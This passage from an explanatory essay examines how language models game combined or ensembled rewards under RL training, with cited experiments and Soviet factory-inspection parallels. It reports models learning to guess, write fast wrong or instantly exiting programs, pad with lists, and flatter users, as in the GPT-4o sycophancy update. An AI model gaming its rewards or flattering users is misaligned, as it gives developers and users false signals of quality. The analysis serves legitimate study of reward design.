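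Dropout also slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were close, at 69.8 and 67.5 per cent in science and 31.5 and 31.2 per cent in medicine. A developer who stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropout.

Finding that moment normally requires an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. When that likelihood stops rising, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric is meant to teach. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the reference judges' highest score, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the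 end.

Neither dropout nor early stopping can add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge also marked answers against rubrics, so we can't tell from their scores whether dropout prevents the losses of accuracy and concision that evaluators found when they judged answers without the rubrics.

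## Adding rewards together with weights

A rubric's score is a weighted sum, usually with one judge marking every item. Developers also add up a handful of rewards from different sources, such as a program that checks the answer, a length limit and a reward model:

reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ

If a correct answer earns 0.9 and a short one earns 0.1, one long correct answer is worth nine short wrong ones.

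The weakness of a weighted sum is that it adds each reward whether or not the others are earned, so a wrong answer still gets 0.1 for being short. The 12-hour worker kept up every task that paid for honest work, because the first hour on each task earned more than later hours. But many rewards for language models are all or nothing, so a model that can collect an easy reward every time may do best by giving up on a hard one.

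Hand-chosen weights caused trouble in self-driving research too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to the reward functions in 19 publications and found several common design faults. As an invented example, suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 50 for a collision. A car that covers 100 kilometres with one collision scores 50, while a car that covers 40 kilometres safely in the same time scores 40. A larger deduction fixes this comparison, but if it's too large, a car that can't yet drive safely scores best by staying parked.

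### How an easy reward crowds out a hard one

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse the problem with a simplified version of training. In terms of their main example, a language model gets a maths problem and can earn one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. It can guess, which always produces a short answer, or work out a solution, which usually produces a long one. It can also do something useless that earns nothing. Two numbers describe the problem:

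- Compatibility (η) is the chance that an answer is both correct and short, which is the same for guessing and solving.
- The primary success rate (ρ) is the chance that a worked solution is correct in the remaining cases.

If compatibility is 0.1 and the primary success rate is 0.9, the two options compare as follows:

| | Guess | Solve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of correct and short | 0.10 | 0.10 |
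| Chance of short only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Chance of correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Chance of neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average reward, equal weights of 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| True value, if correctness counts 0.9 and brevity 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

Guessing earns slightly more because guesses are always short, while solutions are sometimes incorrect. With equal weights, the difference is (1 − η)(1 − ρ)/2, or 0.045 here. Guessing would earn more even if solutions were correct 99% of the time.

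Li and colleagues' first theorem extends this result from average reward to training. It covers any aggregation rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually makes the model guess every time, even if it initially had a high probability of solving. This is because an answer's advantage never falls when its reward rises, and guessing tends to get the higher reward.

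The shift to guessing can be hard to predict because the model may improve first. In one calculation, the model starts by solving 45 per cent of the time, guessing 5 per cent and doing something useless the other 50 per cent. At first it solves more often, since solving is better than doing nothing, and the true value of its answers rises. Guessing then takes over, reaching 99 per cent after about 10,000 updates, and true value falls towards 0.19.

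The theorem leaves out the randomness in which answers the model writes, and it doesn't give the time the takeover needs. In one of the slower cases that Li and colleagues calculate, the takeover needs a million updates, so training could easily end first. Guessing also isn't always gaming, because a developer who values the two rewards equally should prefer it. But if the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, guessing is gaming whenever ρ is above about 0.11.

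### Choosing the weights

The natural fix is to give correctness more weight. In the example above, solving has a higher average reward than guessing whenever the weight on brevity is below about 0.47. Harder problems need a smaller weight on brevity, because it has to be less than ρ times the weight on correctness. If only one attempted solution in ten succeeds, then even with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, guessing has a slightly higher average reward than solving (0.19 against 0.181). Guessing may be the right choice on a nearly hopeless problem, but the model could learn to guess on problems it can solve too.

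GRPO magnifies small differences in score, as it did with the trick that won one rubric criterion out of thirty, so giving an objective a small weight doesn't always limit its influence. On a hard problem, the size of the weight makes no difference until the model gets some answers right. If all eight answers are wrong and one of them is short, the short answer gets the same large advantage whether brevity has a weight of 1 or 0.001.

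Li and colleagues calculated how large the weight on brevity can be, as a fraction of the weight on correctness, before guessing takes over. These figures assume that no answer is both correct and short:

| Chance that a solution succeeds | Limit judged by average reward | Limit under GRPO, if the model mostly solves at first | Limit under GRPO, if it mostly guesses at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
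| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None found, down to 0.001 |

With GRPO, the largest safe weight is higher than average reward would suggest on easy problems, and lower or even zero on hard ones. Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for most of them can still train the model to guess on the rest.

Changing the weights can also have little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for using no more than 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With equal weights, training with GRPO cut the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths contest, from 85.6 to 2.1 per cent. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed that share by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly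 raised it.

### Putting the rewards on the same scale

Equal weights don't give two rewards equal influence if one varies more than the other. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how closely GRPO's advantage follows each component. When the components are uncorrelated and the groups are large, the correlation between component i and the advantage is:

σᵢ / σ

Here σᵢ is the component's standard deviation and σ is the total reward's. If two components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, and the model learns almost entirely from the second component.

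Their method, MO-GRPO, applies GRPO's subtraction and division to each component separately, then adds the normalised components together. Both correlations become 0.71, whatever the rewards' original scales.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a Llama model that was supposed to translate English into easily readable Japanese learned to answer in simple English. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability. The same thing happened with Chinese, where they measured how often the model wrote in another language. GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in the training, also judged whether each answer was better than the untrained model's:

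| Training method, English to Chinese | Answers not in Chinese | Preferred to the untrained model's |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO, readability score penalises other languages | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO, with the same penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

The untrained model wrote in another language 14.7 per cent of the time, so MO-GRPO reduced a fault that GRPO had made much worse. The judge's preference is good evidence that translation improved overall, because it is a held-out measure. But repairing the readability score helped about as much as normalising the rewards.

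Ichihara and colleagues also measured each reward's average and spread once, on older translation data, and kept those scales fixed during training. The model didn't game the rewards under that method, so normalising at every step wasn't essential either. In this experiment, a weighted sum worked once the weights allowed for the rewards' different scales.

MO-GRPO helped less when the rewards conflicted. In a test of general instruction following, one reward came from a reward model that tends to score long answers higher, and the other measured how closely an answer's length matched that of a reference text. GRPO raised the first score and lowered the second. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, which avoided the drop in the second score but also gave up most of the benefit of training.

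Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which also normalises each reward within the group, then rescales the total across the whole training batch. They were concerned that GRPO discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers and one earns no reward. GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two, while GDPO doubles the advantage if it earns two.

Liu and colleagues report modest gains from using GDPO instead of GRPO. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the model followed the required answer format more often with GDPO. On maths problems, GDPO usually matched or beat GRPO on accuracy and produced fewer overlong answers.

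Even so, the easier reward came first under both methods. A model trained on maths reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO. On AIME, all three models that Liu and colleagues trained this way ended up less accurate than before training:

| Accuracy on AIME | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
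| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Their answers had become much shorter, and accuracy on easier benchmarks mostly rose. Whether the drop in AIME accuracy counts as harm depends on how much the developer values short answers to hard problems.

### Tests on mathematics and programming

Li and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on hard maths problems for 500 steps. One reward was always for a correct final answer. The other was for either an answer under 200 tokens, which a developer might want, or a negative final answer, which stood in for a flaw in the scoring program. Only about 5 per cent of the problems had negative answers.

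The table gives the percentage of unseen problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts:

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
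| Each reward normalised (MO-GRPO) | 15.1 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| Lagrangian | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |

Correctness-only training is the fairest comparison because many of the untrained models' answers were probably cut off. They averaged almost 500 tokens, and the limit was 512.

With equal weights, the brevity reward reduced the average answer to 9 tokens. One problem was to find the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. After correctness-only training, the smaller model worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. After training on the equal sum, it gave only the answer 1. Similarly, the reward for negative answers made at least 99.9 per cent of final answers negative.

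Equal weights on correctness and brevity did, however, produce more answers that were both correct and short than correctness-only training did (11.9 per cent against 4.3 per cent for the smaller model, and 20.7 per cent against 11.8 per cent for the larger). Li and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses. A developer who had no use for long answers might still prefer the model that guesses, but one who wanted it to solve the problems would not.

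Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked in one case out of four. When the second reward was for negative answers, the larger model kept nearly all its ability and gave negative answers only 4.1 per cent of the time. The smaller model collapsed under every weight that Li and colleagues tried between 0.1 and 0.5, though smaller weights delayed the collapse. Rubric dropout, which here left out the second reward half the time, produced the same difference between the two models, so it is probably not just chance. The larger model learned to solve more of the problems, which should make a small weight safer, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The same weights failed on the larger model when the second reward was for brevity.

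Normalising each reward didn't help, although it had worked in translation. Both rewards were already either 0 or 1, so scale wasn't the problem. Normalising can favour the easy reward early in training, because it gives a larger advantage for whichever reward fewer answers earn. If one answer in a group of eight is short and two are correct, the short one gets an advantage of 2.6 for brevity, while each correct one gets 1.7 for correctness. Short answers were rarer than correct ones before training, at 2.4 per cent of the smaller model's answers compared with 6.8 per cent.

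The first theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, but Li and colleagues calculated how it behaves in their simplified version of training. With the starting point described earlier and a primary success rate of 0.9, the model ends up guessing when compatibility is 0.1 and solving when it is 0.2. Normalising may therefore work only when good answers earn both rewards often enough.

The Lagrangian version adjusts the weight on the second reward during training. The weight starts at 0.5, rises while fewer than half of the answers earn that reward, and falls while more than half do. Once the easy behaviour had taken over, the weight dropped to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the Qwen models didn't recover. Perhaps they no longer wrote enough real solutions for the correctness reward to reinforce. This method set a minimum for brevity or negative answers, so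 we can infer little from the result about constraints that set a minimum for correctness.

Li and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting version. A weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and a penalty 100 times as strong prevented it only by stopping the model from learning much.

Results varied more across other models. Two Llama models collapsed on the negative-answer task under equal weights, normalisation and the Lagrangian. With the brevity reward, some Llama runs collapsed to bare guesses, but others kept more than half of their answers correct by reasoning within the limit. With the negative-answer reward, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model matched correctness-only training for most of the run. Its accuracy then fell to 4.4 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent under correctness-only training, a drop that a shorter run would not have shown.

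The same pattern appeared on programming problems. When the second reward was for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, weighting the two rewards equally cut the smaller model's success rate from 32.5 to 9.6 per cent and the larger model's from 59.3 to 35.0 per cent. The models wrote fast programs that gave wrong answers. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, the smaller model learned to write programs that exited immediately, and it solved none of the problems.

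All the second rewards were synthetic, and the reward for negative answers was useless by design. The training problems were also hard for these models, and the theory predicts the most trouble on hard problems. The experiments therefore show that a weighted sum can destroy the main skill, but they don't show how often this happens with the rewards developers normally combine. A gate that gave the second reward only to correct answers avoided most of the damage, so the second rewards did harm mainly because wrong answers could receive them.

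### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a case in which the extra rewards had a practical purpose. Verma was training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia text. Correctness alone couldn't distinguish an agent that found the answer from one that happened to remember it, so Verma used five components:

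| Component | Effect on reward |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the answer and the correct one | Adds |
| Grounding: overlap between the answer and the retrieved text | Adds |
| Number of searches | Subtracts |
| Repeated or very similar searches | Subtracts |
| Badly formed search commands | Subtracts |

An agent can score well on the last four without answering correctly. If it makes one well-formed search and copies words from whatever the search returns, it loses little to penalties and its answer counts as grounded.

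By step 1,000, the agent was making about one search per question and about 88 per cent of its answers counted as grounded. Its training score had risen to about 0.50. But on questions outside the training set, the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from about 26.8 per cent at step 500 to 19.9 per cent. At step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong, cut-off answers. Verma doubled the length limit in case it was the cause, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

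The fall in accuracy is less certain than the collapse. Two later evaluations of another version of the agent, each using 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and Verma hasn't been able to reconcile them. Differences in evaluation can therefore produce a gap as large as the reported fall. The results also come from one practitioner's runs on a small budget.

Verma also found evidence in favour of extra rewards. An agent trained on correctness alone searched excessively and collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. In the same set of comparisons, an agent trained on the full weighted sum lasted longer, although its performance declined. Verma argues that several different rewards are unlikely to stop providing a training signal at the same time. This fits how GRPO works, because it learns from reward differences within a group of answers, and equally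 correct answers can still differ in grounding or in how much searching they took. An extra reward can keep training going while steering it in the wrong direction.

### The user-feedback reward in GPT-4o

The best-known case from a deployed product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, which made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI explained in *expanding on sycophancy*, published in May 2025, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users can give a thumbs-up to an answer for being pleasant, and pleasing someone is easier than helping with a hard problem.

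OpenAI believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted on the blog of software developer Willison, 2025). Adding rewards can weaken the original one even if its weight stays the same. In MO-GRPO, for example, the correlation between one component and the advantage is 1/√K when there are K uncorrelated components, so it falls from 1 to 0.71 with a second component and to 0.58 with a third.

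OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it comes from an early assessment of several simultaneous changes. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said instead that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That suggests a poor measure of what users wanted as well as a poor balance between measures. Changing the weights would help with the balance, but the ratings would still reward flattery.

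### When a second reward helps

Some rewards are hard to get without also making progress on the main goal. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. They gave it one reward for passing tests and, only when the program passed every test, another for keeping the answer short. When they added a third reward for programs that ran without errors, the share of programs with errors on one benchmark, CodeContests, fell from 14.1 to 3.9 per cent under ordinary GRPO, and the average share of tests passed rose from 63.2 to 65.6 per cent.

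A program that passes its tests must also run, so every full success on the main goal also earns the new reward. Li and colleagues would call this high compatibility. By contrast, no correct program could earn their reward for finishing within 3 milliseconds. However, after the new reward was added, a larger share of answers exceeded the length limit on three of the four benchmarks, so part of the gain in working code may have come from sacrificing brevity.

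The second reward can also cover something the first one omits. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators using GenEval, an automatic check that a picture meets the prompt's compositional requirements. Trained on GenEval alone, the generators produced the right objects but often simplified the background or left it out. Adding a reward model trained on human preferences made the scenes richer and the compositions more natural. The gaming became milder and started later, but with enough training the shortcuts could still take over, and Liang and colleagues recommend stopping training early.

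The evidence that gaming became milder comes mainly from comparing pictures. Part of the delay may also be due to slower progress, because each score rose less when the generator trained on several rewards. In a separate experiment, the newer of the two generators reached 0.92 on GenEval when trained on three equally weighted rewards, compared with 0.98 when trained on GenEval alone. Its human-preference score reached 0.31 with the three rewards and 0.36 when trained on that reward alone, both well above the untrained generator's 0.18.

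In Liang and colleagues' experiments, penalising the generator for drifting from the original also delayed gaming, but once it reached the same reward as an unpenalised generator, its pictures had much the same faults. This is a reason to take slower progress seriously as an explanation.

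## Measuring the same thing twice

A weighted sum of correctness and brevity rewards two different qualities. A planner who sends a second inspector to check the thickness of the same sheet still rewards only one, but tries to measure it more reliably. The second inspector can catch thick sheet that the first one passed, but if neither is told to check the finish, the factory can still neglect it. A second measurement of the same quality can correct mistaken or faked scores, but it can't add a quality that the first one left out.

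### When a second check helps

Suppose a works sends out 1,000 faulty sheets and each inspector misses 10 per cent of faults. The first inspector passes 100 of the sheets. If the second inspector's mistakes are independent of the first's, he misses 10 of those 100, so 1 per cent of the faults get past both. If both inspectors use the same worn gauge, they miss the same 100 sheets, and 10 per cent still get through. In general, the share that gets past both is:

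0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

ρ is the correlation between the inspectors' mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, the inspectors let through 5.5 per cent of faults.

These figures assume that the works keeps producing the same mix of faults. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of fault, and each inspector overlooks two kinds, including one that both overlook. Each inspector then misses 10 per cent of faults, and 5 per cent get past both. But a director who learns which faults get through will cut corners only in the way that both inspectors overlook, and then every fault gets through. Training a model against two judges can have the same effect without anyone identifying what both judges overlook. An answer that fools both judges scores higher than one that fools only one, so training makes answers that fool both more likely.

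Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this for judges that give scores. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average score is as accurate as the average of this many independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 5 judges are worth | 20 judges are worth | Limit, however many judges |
|---|---|---|---|
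| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Extra judges also limit the damage when a system writes K answers and submits the one with the highest average score. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error. This limit excludes any error that is the same for every answer to the question, since it can't affect which answer wins. With 64 answers and a standard deviation of 1 for each judge's error, the limit is 2.9 for one judge, 1.3 for five independent judges and 2.2 for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

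Agreement between judges can't rule out a shared error. If three judges each score an answer 8, it may be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and all three overrated it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation using only those scores can show which is true. Disagreement can mislead too, because judges with large but independent errors disagree a lot and can still produce an accurate average.

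The developer therefore needs a measure from outside the panel. Afrin and Shihab show that a single outside judge isn't enough, because its random errors can't be told apart from an error shared by the whole panel. They suggest two outside measures that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a judge that isn't used in training.

### Combining several reward models

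A group of reward models that score the same answer is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score (the worst-case rule), and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. In this invented example, the penalty is half the variance of the scores:

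| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad, fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Bad, fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average ranks the answer that one model overrates above the good answer, while the other two rules don't. All three rules fail when every model overrates a bad answer. The worst-case rule can also reject a good answer because a single model underrates it.

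Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true objective. They used its comparisons to train five much smaller reward models, which usually had 44 million parameters each. The five had the same base model and training data, and differed only in random choices such as the order of the data. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters.

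In the first experiment, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. This raised the final true score by about 30 per cent over a single reward model when the comparisons were clean, and by about 75 per cent when some were reversed. There was no overoptimisation with the worst-case rule or the disagreement penalty, but there was with the average when some comparisons were reversed.

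Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score. Disagreement among the five models grew by about two and a half times when the policy trained on their average with reversed comparisons, but by only about 20 per cent with the disagreement penalty. This is consistent with the policy finding answers that some of the models overrated.

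The reversed comparisons were random, which probably made the ensemble look better than it would with human raters. Random mistakes push different models in different directions, so combining the models can cancel many of the errors. But if raters consistently overrate longer answers, every model can learn the same mistake.

### Why reward models from the same base share errors

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model and is then trained on comparisons that usually fit more than one rule. If the preferred summaries tend to be both more accurate and slightly longer, the model could learn to reward accuracy, length or a mixture. Its earlier training influences which rule it learns. Two reward models with the same base are therefore likely to make similar mistakes on answers unlike those in the comparisons, and training against them produces more and more such answers.

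Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by training five base models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random starting values and which part of the same body of text each model saw. They then trained five reward models from each base, or 25 per task and size. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two reward models with different bases were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, the picks differed more than half the time. The picked answers also scored higher on other reward models with the same base than on reward models with different bases.

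Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model judged how often the summary that each ensemble chose was better than an ordinary one:

| Reward model used to choose | Chosen summary judged better |
|---|---|
| A single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same base | 87.3% |
| Five models with different bases | 90% |

When scores were averaged, using different bases more than doubled the benefit of the ensemble. The worst-case rule did worse than averaging overall, but slightly better with smaller reward models on this task.

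The judge in that comparison was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on those preferences. PaLM 2 also favoured the ensembles, but revealed more gaming after reinforcement learning than the first judge had.

Some kinds of gaming survived even with different bases:

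- A model trained to be helpful gave about half its answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of the answers in the human comparisons were lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided mistakes by saying less.

The human comparisons slightly favoured longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. The comparisons didn't favour lists, so the habit of writing lists must have had another source. Training against individual members separately also produced lists in about half the answers for three of the five. An error that most members share can therefore be enough to skew the average.

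### Judges from different companies

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against an ensemble of unbiased reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward as the ensemble grows. If the models share a bias, training still converges, but to the result of training on their biased average. Suppose every model scores lists one point too high and also makes random errors. Averaging a hundred models removes nearly all the random error but none of the one-point bias.

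Using models from different developers should make their errors less similar, but it doesn't always prevent gaming. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to solve school maths problems without access to the correct answers. Four language models from different families judged each solution, and the reward was the average log probability they gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Using four judges made the reward smoother than using one, but didn't stop the model from gaming it.

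This combination rule was already fairly cautious, because one sceptical judge could lower the result a lot. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 90 per cent and one gives it 1 per cent, the ordinary average is 68 per cent, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 29 per cent. However, one of the four judges was the model in training, so part of the rise in reward may have come from that judge becoming more lenient.

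Judges of very different quality can share weaknesses, as Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong rubric judges did. In such cases, a better judge can help more than a second weak one with the same blind spots.

Training several base models takes a lot of compute, which pushes developers towards less independent ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that avoid this by having the reward models share most of one network and differ only in their final layer or in small added parts. The version with added parts resisted gaming better than the one with separate final layers, but both keep the shared base that limited the ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

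### The Soviet Seal of Quality

Soviet factories had their own quality-control departments, but these answered to directors who needed the output. The State Seal of Quality, introduced in 1967, added the judgement of a commission drawn from the producer's ministry, the State Committee for Standards and the product's customers. Products the commission placed in the top category could carry the seal for a few years, and the enterprise could charge more for them and earn larger bonuses.

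Goods with the seal rose from 6.5 per cent of industrial output in 1975 to 15.2 per cent in 1980. Schroeder doubted that quality had really improved, and the way the seal worked supports her doubt. The producer's ministry helped to award the seal but also benefited when its enterprises met their targets, which by 1979 included one for goods in the top category. The higher price that came with the seal also helped an enterprise meet its sales target. Because an award lasted for years, a factory could submit a good product and then let quality slip in later batches.

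None of this shows how much of the increase was false. Some products probably did improve, and an enterprise could also raise the share by making more of a product that already deserved its seal. But enterprises and ministries had reason to raise the number of seals, so it couldn't serve as a held-out measure of quality.

Evidence from the next decade suggests that many factories paid little attention to standards. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987) quotes a description of some products' technical documents as "literally buried in dust" and untouched for ten years. Those ten years overlap by several years with the period in which the share of goods with the seal more than doubled.

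### State Acceptance in 1987

In January 1987, the Soviet government put outside inspectors into about 1,500 civilian plants under a scheme called State Acceptance (*gospriemka*). These plants made up only 3 per cent of industrial enterprises but produced a fifth of industrial output and 60 per cent of civilian machinery. The inspectors could refuse bad products, whereas an earlier quality seal had only added a reward for good ones. Refused goods didn't count towards the plan until they passed, and workers and managers could lose their bonuses.

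The effect was immediate. In January and February, rejected goods awaiting repair averaged 10 to 20 per cent of production. Industrial growth in the first quarter was only 0.6 per cent, though severe winter weather and transport problems also contributed. The General Secretary, Mikhail Gorbachev, acknowledged that workers at some plants had lost 20 to 30 per cent of their wages. At a plant in Kazakhstan, none of the truck scales passed inspection, and workers stopped work because they thought the inspectors were being unfair.

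Some of the response was real improvement. Factories made or borrowed measuring instruments, workers began to consult the technical standards, and a few plants brought in better machinery. A machine-tool plant near Moscow tied its bonus to whether goods passed inspection on the first, second or third attempt. But the CIA found that the gains were often in how goods looked rather than in other aspects of quality, which suggests that factories concentrated on what was easiest to improve and inspect.

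Other factories went around the inspectors:

- One delayed its checks until dark, when defects were harder to see.
- A machine-tool factory hid the specifications so that inspectors couldn't check goods against them.
- A director attached old acceptance stamps to goods that inspectors had rejected.
- At least four factories called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, then delivered what they made without inspection.
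- Rejected bicycles and mopeds in Latvia went straight to shops instead of back for repair, and still counted towards the plan.

Here the gaming moved into the measurement itself. Many workers also had no honest way to improve quality. A Communist Party journal attributed 20 per cent of quality problems to workers and 80 per cent to management. A worker who lost a bonus because of a bad design or poor steel couldn't earn it back by working more carefully.

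Even a second stamp did not guarantee quality. A woman in Moscow saved for three years to buy a colour television. It had both the factory's quality-control mark and the State Acceptance stamp, but its legs were different lengths and the screen went blank after an hour and a half.

### How the inspectors relented

From March, some inspectors relaxed their standards so that enterprises could meet their quarterly plans. One plant sent the same defective industrial scales back to an inspector four times in a day, until he passed them. Repeated submission would weaken even an honest check. If an inspector misses a fault one time in ten and each attempt is independent, a faulty item has a 34 per cent chance of passing within four attempts. Bribery was probably involved elsewhere, since the Soviet press reported that some inspectors had lost their jobs for "poor moral standards".

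Officials also relaxed the rules openly. A Kazakh instrument plant obtained a five-month exemption, and a television factory persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and types of defects they recorded. By early June, an instrument plant near Moscow had received more than 40 "temporary" changes to its technical documents, which allowed it to keep producing substandard goods. Some of these concessions were understandable, because the plants had old equipment and received poor materials from suppliers outside the scheme.

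Rejections fell by 20 per cent between the first and second quarters. Official figures translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1988) show that inspectors rejected only 0.5 per cent of the output submitted in September and 0.3 per cent in October. Rates were higher for some goods, including 6.1 per cent for washing machines, 4.9 per cent for quartz watches and 2.6 per cent for televisions.

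Few rejections were final. Inspectors turned back goods worth 90 million roubles in September and October, but definitively rejected only 45 million roubles' worth from January to October. If factories submitted goods all year at about the rate of those two months, final rejections came to roughly 0.04 per cent of output. Factories may have repaired the other rejected goods properly, or inspectors may have passed them on a later attempt with the faults still there.

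A falling rejection rate therefore can't show whether goods were improving or inspectors were becoming more lenient. The evidence for both is mostly anecdotal, because the CIA relied largely on Soviet newspapers from the first half of 1987. The evidence shows many ways factories evaded the scheme, but not how common each was or whether the average product was better than a year earlier.

### Whether independence and the power to reject were enough

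The contrast between good Soviet weapons and poor Soviet consumer goods was an old one, and State Acceptance borrowed a method from the defence industry. The armed forces kept their own representatives at defence plants, where they could reject finished weapons as well as the parts and materials that arrived from suppliers. The three kinds of outside check differed in several ways:

| | Seal of Quality | State Acceptance | Military representatives |
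|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from the producer | Partly, since the ministry took part | Yes | Yes |
| Could refuse delivery | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answered to the user of the goods | Only some members | No | Yes |
| Checked supplies coming in | No | At a few plants | Yes |

Independence and the power to reject goods help explain why State Acceptance disrupted production and the seal didn't. Its inspectors relented even though they still had both on paper. A likely reason is that they were independent of the factory but not of the pressure for output. The government that sent them also wanted the plan fulfilled, and Gorbachev insisted in June 1987 that the existing five-year plan still applied. Inspectors and managers therefore had the same reason to pass doubtful goods at the end of a quarter, much as two reward models with the same base can overrate an answer for the same reason.

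A military representative worked for the organisation that would have to use the weapon, so he had a reason to refuse a bad one even when that put the plant behind schedule. Supporters of market reform wanted to give civilian buyers a similar role, and one economic journalist argued in March 1987 that the purchaser was the best controller of production. But a buyer can refuse faulty goods only if it can wait or buy elsewhere. The head of the State Committee for Standards expected markets to take over most quality regulation eventually, but thought state inspectors would still be necessary where customers had no choice of producer.

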